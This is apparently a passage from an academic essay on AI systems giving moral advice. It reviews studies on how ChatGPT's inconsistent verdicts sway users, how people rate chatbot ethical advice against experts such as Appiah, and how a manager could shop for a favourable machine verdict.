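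These replies work best when there is some reason to think the adviser is more reliable than the person asking. The man in Jones's example can learn from experience that the women notice things he misses. The main evidence for Delphi's reliability is its agreement with crowdworkers. McGrath's problem applies to this evidence, because nobody has checked the crowdworkers against anything except other people's opinions. *Limitations of Computational Morality* makes the related point that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that a machine can have it. Philosophers have yet to examine these assumptions properly in light of debates about moral knowledge.

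Delphi's verdicts also come without reasons, so they can't supply the understanding that Hills considers important. A chatbot can explain its verdicts. If it says that reading someone's messages violates their trust, the user can think this over and may come to see why the act is wrong without relying on the chatbot's word. The explanation can help in this way even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model produced its verdict. But the user has to assess the argument, and a persuasive bad argument can mislead them.

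Even a bare verdict can be useful as a prediction of how people will react. Someone who struggles to tell what others will consider rude could learn from Delphi that most people would object to running a blender at 5am. Other people's annoyance is a moral reason not to do it, so the user can reach a sound conclusion without treating the model as an authority on right and wrong. This works less well for questions such as whether eating meat is wrong, where other people's reactions are not the main issue.

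### How people respond to machine verdicts

People seem to rely on moral testimony despite philosophers' doubts about it. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it, although the questions differed only in wording. The researchers showed each participant one of six answers, three on each side, before asking for the participant's own judgment.

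Half of the experiment's conditions concerned diverting a runaway trolley from five people to one, and half concerned pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it. Participants read advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. In both dilemmas, they found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice for it than after reading advice against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's judgment.

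Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot did little to reduce its influence. In the bridge case, the advice seemed to sway participants less when it was attributed to ChatGPT, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The trolley case showed no sign of a difference.

Participants also underestimated the effect on themselves. When Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. That figure alone is weak evidence, since many of them may have been right. Stronger evidence is that people who had read arguments for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have favoured it without advice. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups' original opinions should have been about the same.

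The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who later remembered both the advice and its source. They had planned this exclusion, but it probably makes the effect look larger than it would be among less attentive readers. Every participant received advice, so the study measures the difference between people given opposite recommendations, not how far either recommendation moved people from their original view.

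Later research suggests the effect is real but limited. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice, but some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those involving negative emotions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military decisions, robots influenced people's moral choices as effectively as human advisors. The effect was temporary, and people often moved back towards their original preferences when they heard different advice.

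People also judge a machine's verdict partly by whether it suits them. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025, *British Journal of Social Psychology*) describes three experiments with 804 people. Participants read about an AI system that had detected an unusual pattern in somebody's decisions. In one story, a loan manager had rejected unusually many same-sex couples. In another, a judge had ruled against polluting companies more often than average. Participants rated whether they would act on the finding, for example by investigating the person, and whether they trusted the system.

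In the first experiment, more conservative participants were less willing to act on findings that suited liberal views and more willing to act on those that suited conservative views. The two effects were small and similar in size. In the second, political agreement also affected how much people trusted the system and whether they thought it was fair. Liberals showed the stronger bias, although Liu and Moore had expected conservatives to. All three samples leaned left, so this may not hold for the general public.

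The AI system in these stories flagged statistical patterns and did not give moral verdicts as Delphi does. The experiments also did not compare it with a human investigator, so people may be just as selective about a human's findings. Still, the results suggest that a machine would struggle to settle political disputes as a neutral referee, because people who already agree with a verdict would treat it as confirmation and those who disagree would question the machine.

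In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people justifications for moral and other choices, written either by people or by one of two GPT-3.5 models. Participants guessed the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They agreed less with judgments they believed came from a machine, whatever the true source. But in difficult dilemmas such as the bridge case, they agreed more with justifications a machine had actually written.

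This could mean that people distrust machines. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so participants may instead have disliked a justification first and then concluded that no person would have written it.

### Perceived quality and borrowed authority

Several studies have found that people rate a chatbot's moral advice at least as highly as an expert's. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. *Scientific American* reported that 900 online evaluators rated the chatbot's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

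Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in that study. They therefore tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release, and gave it a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. In their first study, 187 people rated GPT-4's advice and Appiah's as about equally useful, and those who chose between them without knowing the source preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The participants included scholars and clergy with expertise in ethics, but too few to show whether experts had a preference.

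A second study with 642 people measured how much the source mattered:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma, with a choice between a human expert and an AI | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The large rise after people read the advice may partly reflect a change in the question. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The smaller difference between the last two rows is more reliable because those participants answered the same question about the same advice. Knowing the sources lowered the preference for the AI's advice by about seven percentage points.

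None of these ratings show that the advice was correct. A rater who compares two answers about infidelity has no answer key and can judge only whether each seems sensible. If raters share a prejudice, they will give higher marks to advice that agrees with it. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, answers for and against the sacrifice both persuaded people, although they can't both be right.

Style also affects ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, they tended to find GPT-4's answers more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than the human ones. But undergraduates had written the human answers, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority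 of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its language. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by imitating Appiah's style, but they accept that their participants judged the content and the writing together.

High ratings do matter for misuse, because they make a verdict worth citing. The staff would give little weight to the opinion of the manager who wants to dismiss an employee for being ill too often, because they know it is self-interested. A verdict from a model with a reputation for good moral advice looks impartial, and the staff have no one to question about how it was reached.

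The manager can also choose which verdict to show the staff. Suppose each new wording of the question has a 10% chance of producing "it's okay", independently of the others. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The staff see only a favourable verdict, not the other attempts. Even if the model's verdicts were usually right, this one would be very weak evidence, because the manager would probably have obtained it whether or not the dismissal was fair.

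Labelling the verdict as machine-made may not help much, because the label mattered little in Krügel and colleagues' experiment. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people read AI advice before revealing its source, so that they assess the arguments first. They acknowledge that this raises questions about manipulation, and a dishonest manager could never reveal the source. The staff would do better to ask the manager for reasons. They could then point out, for example, that the employee's illness was temporary or that the company had promised sick leave, and the manager would have to answer those points whatever the model's verdict.
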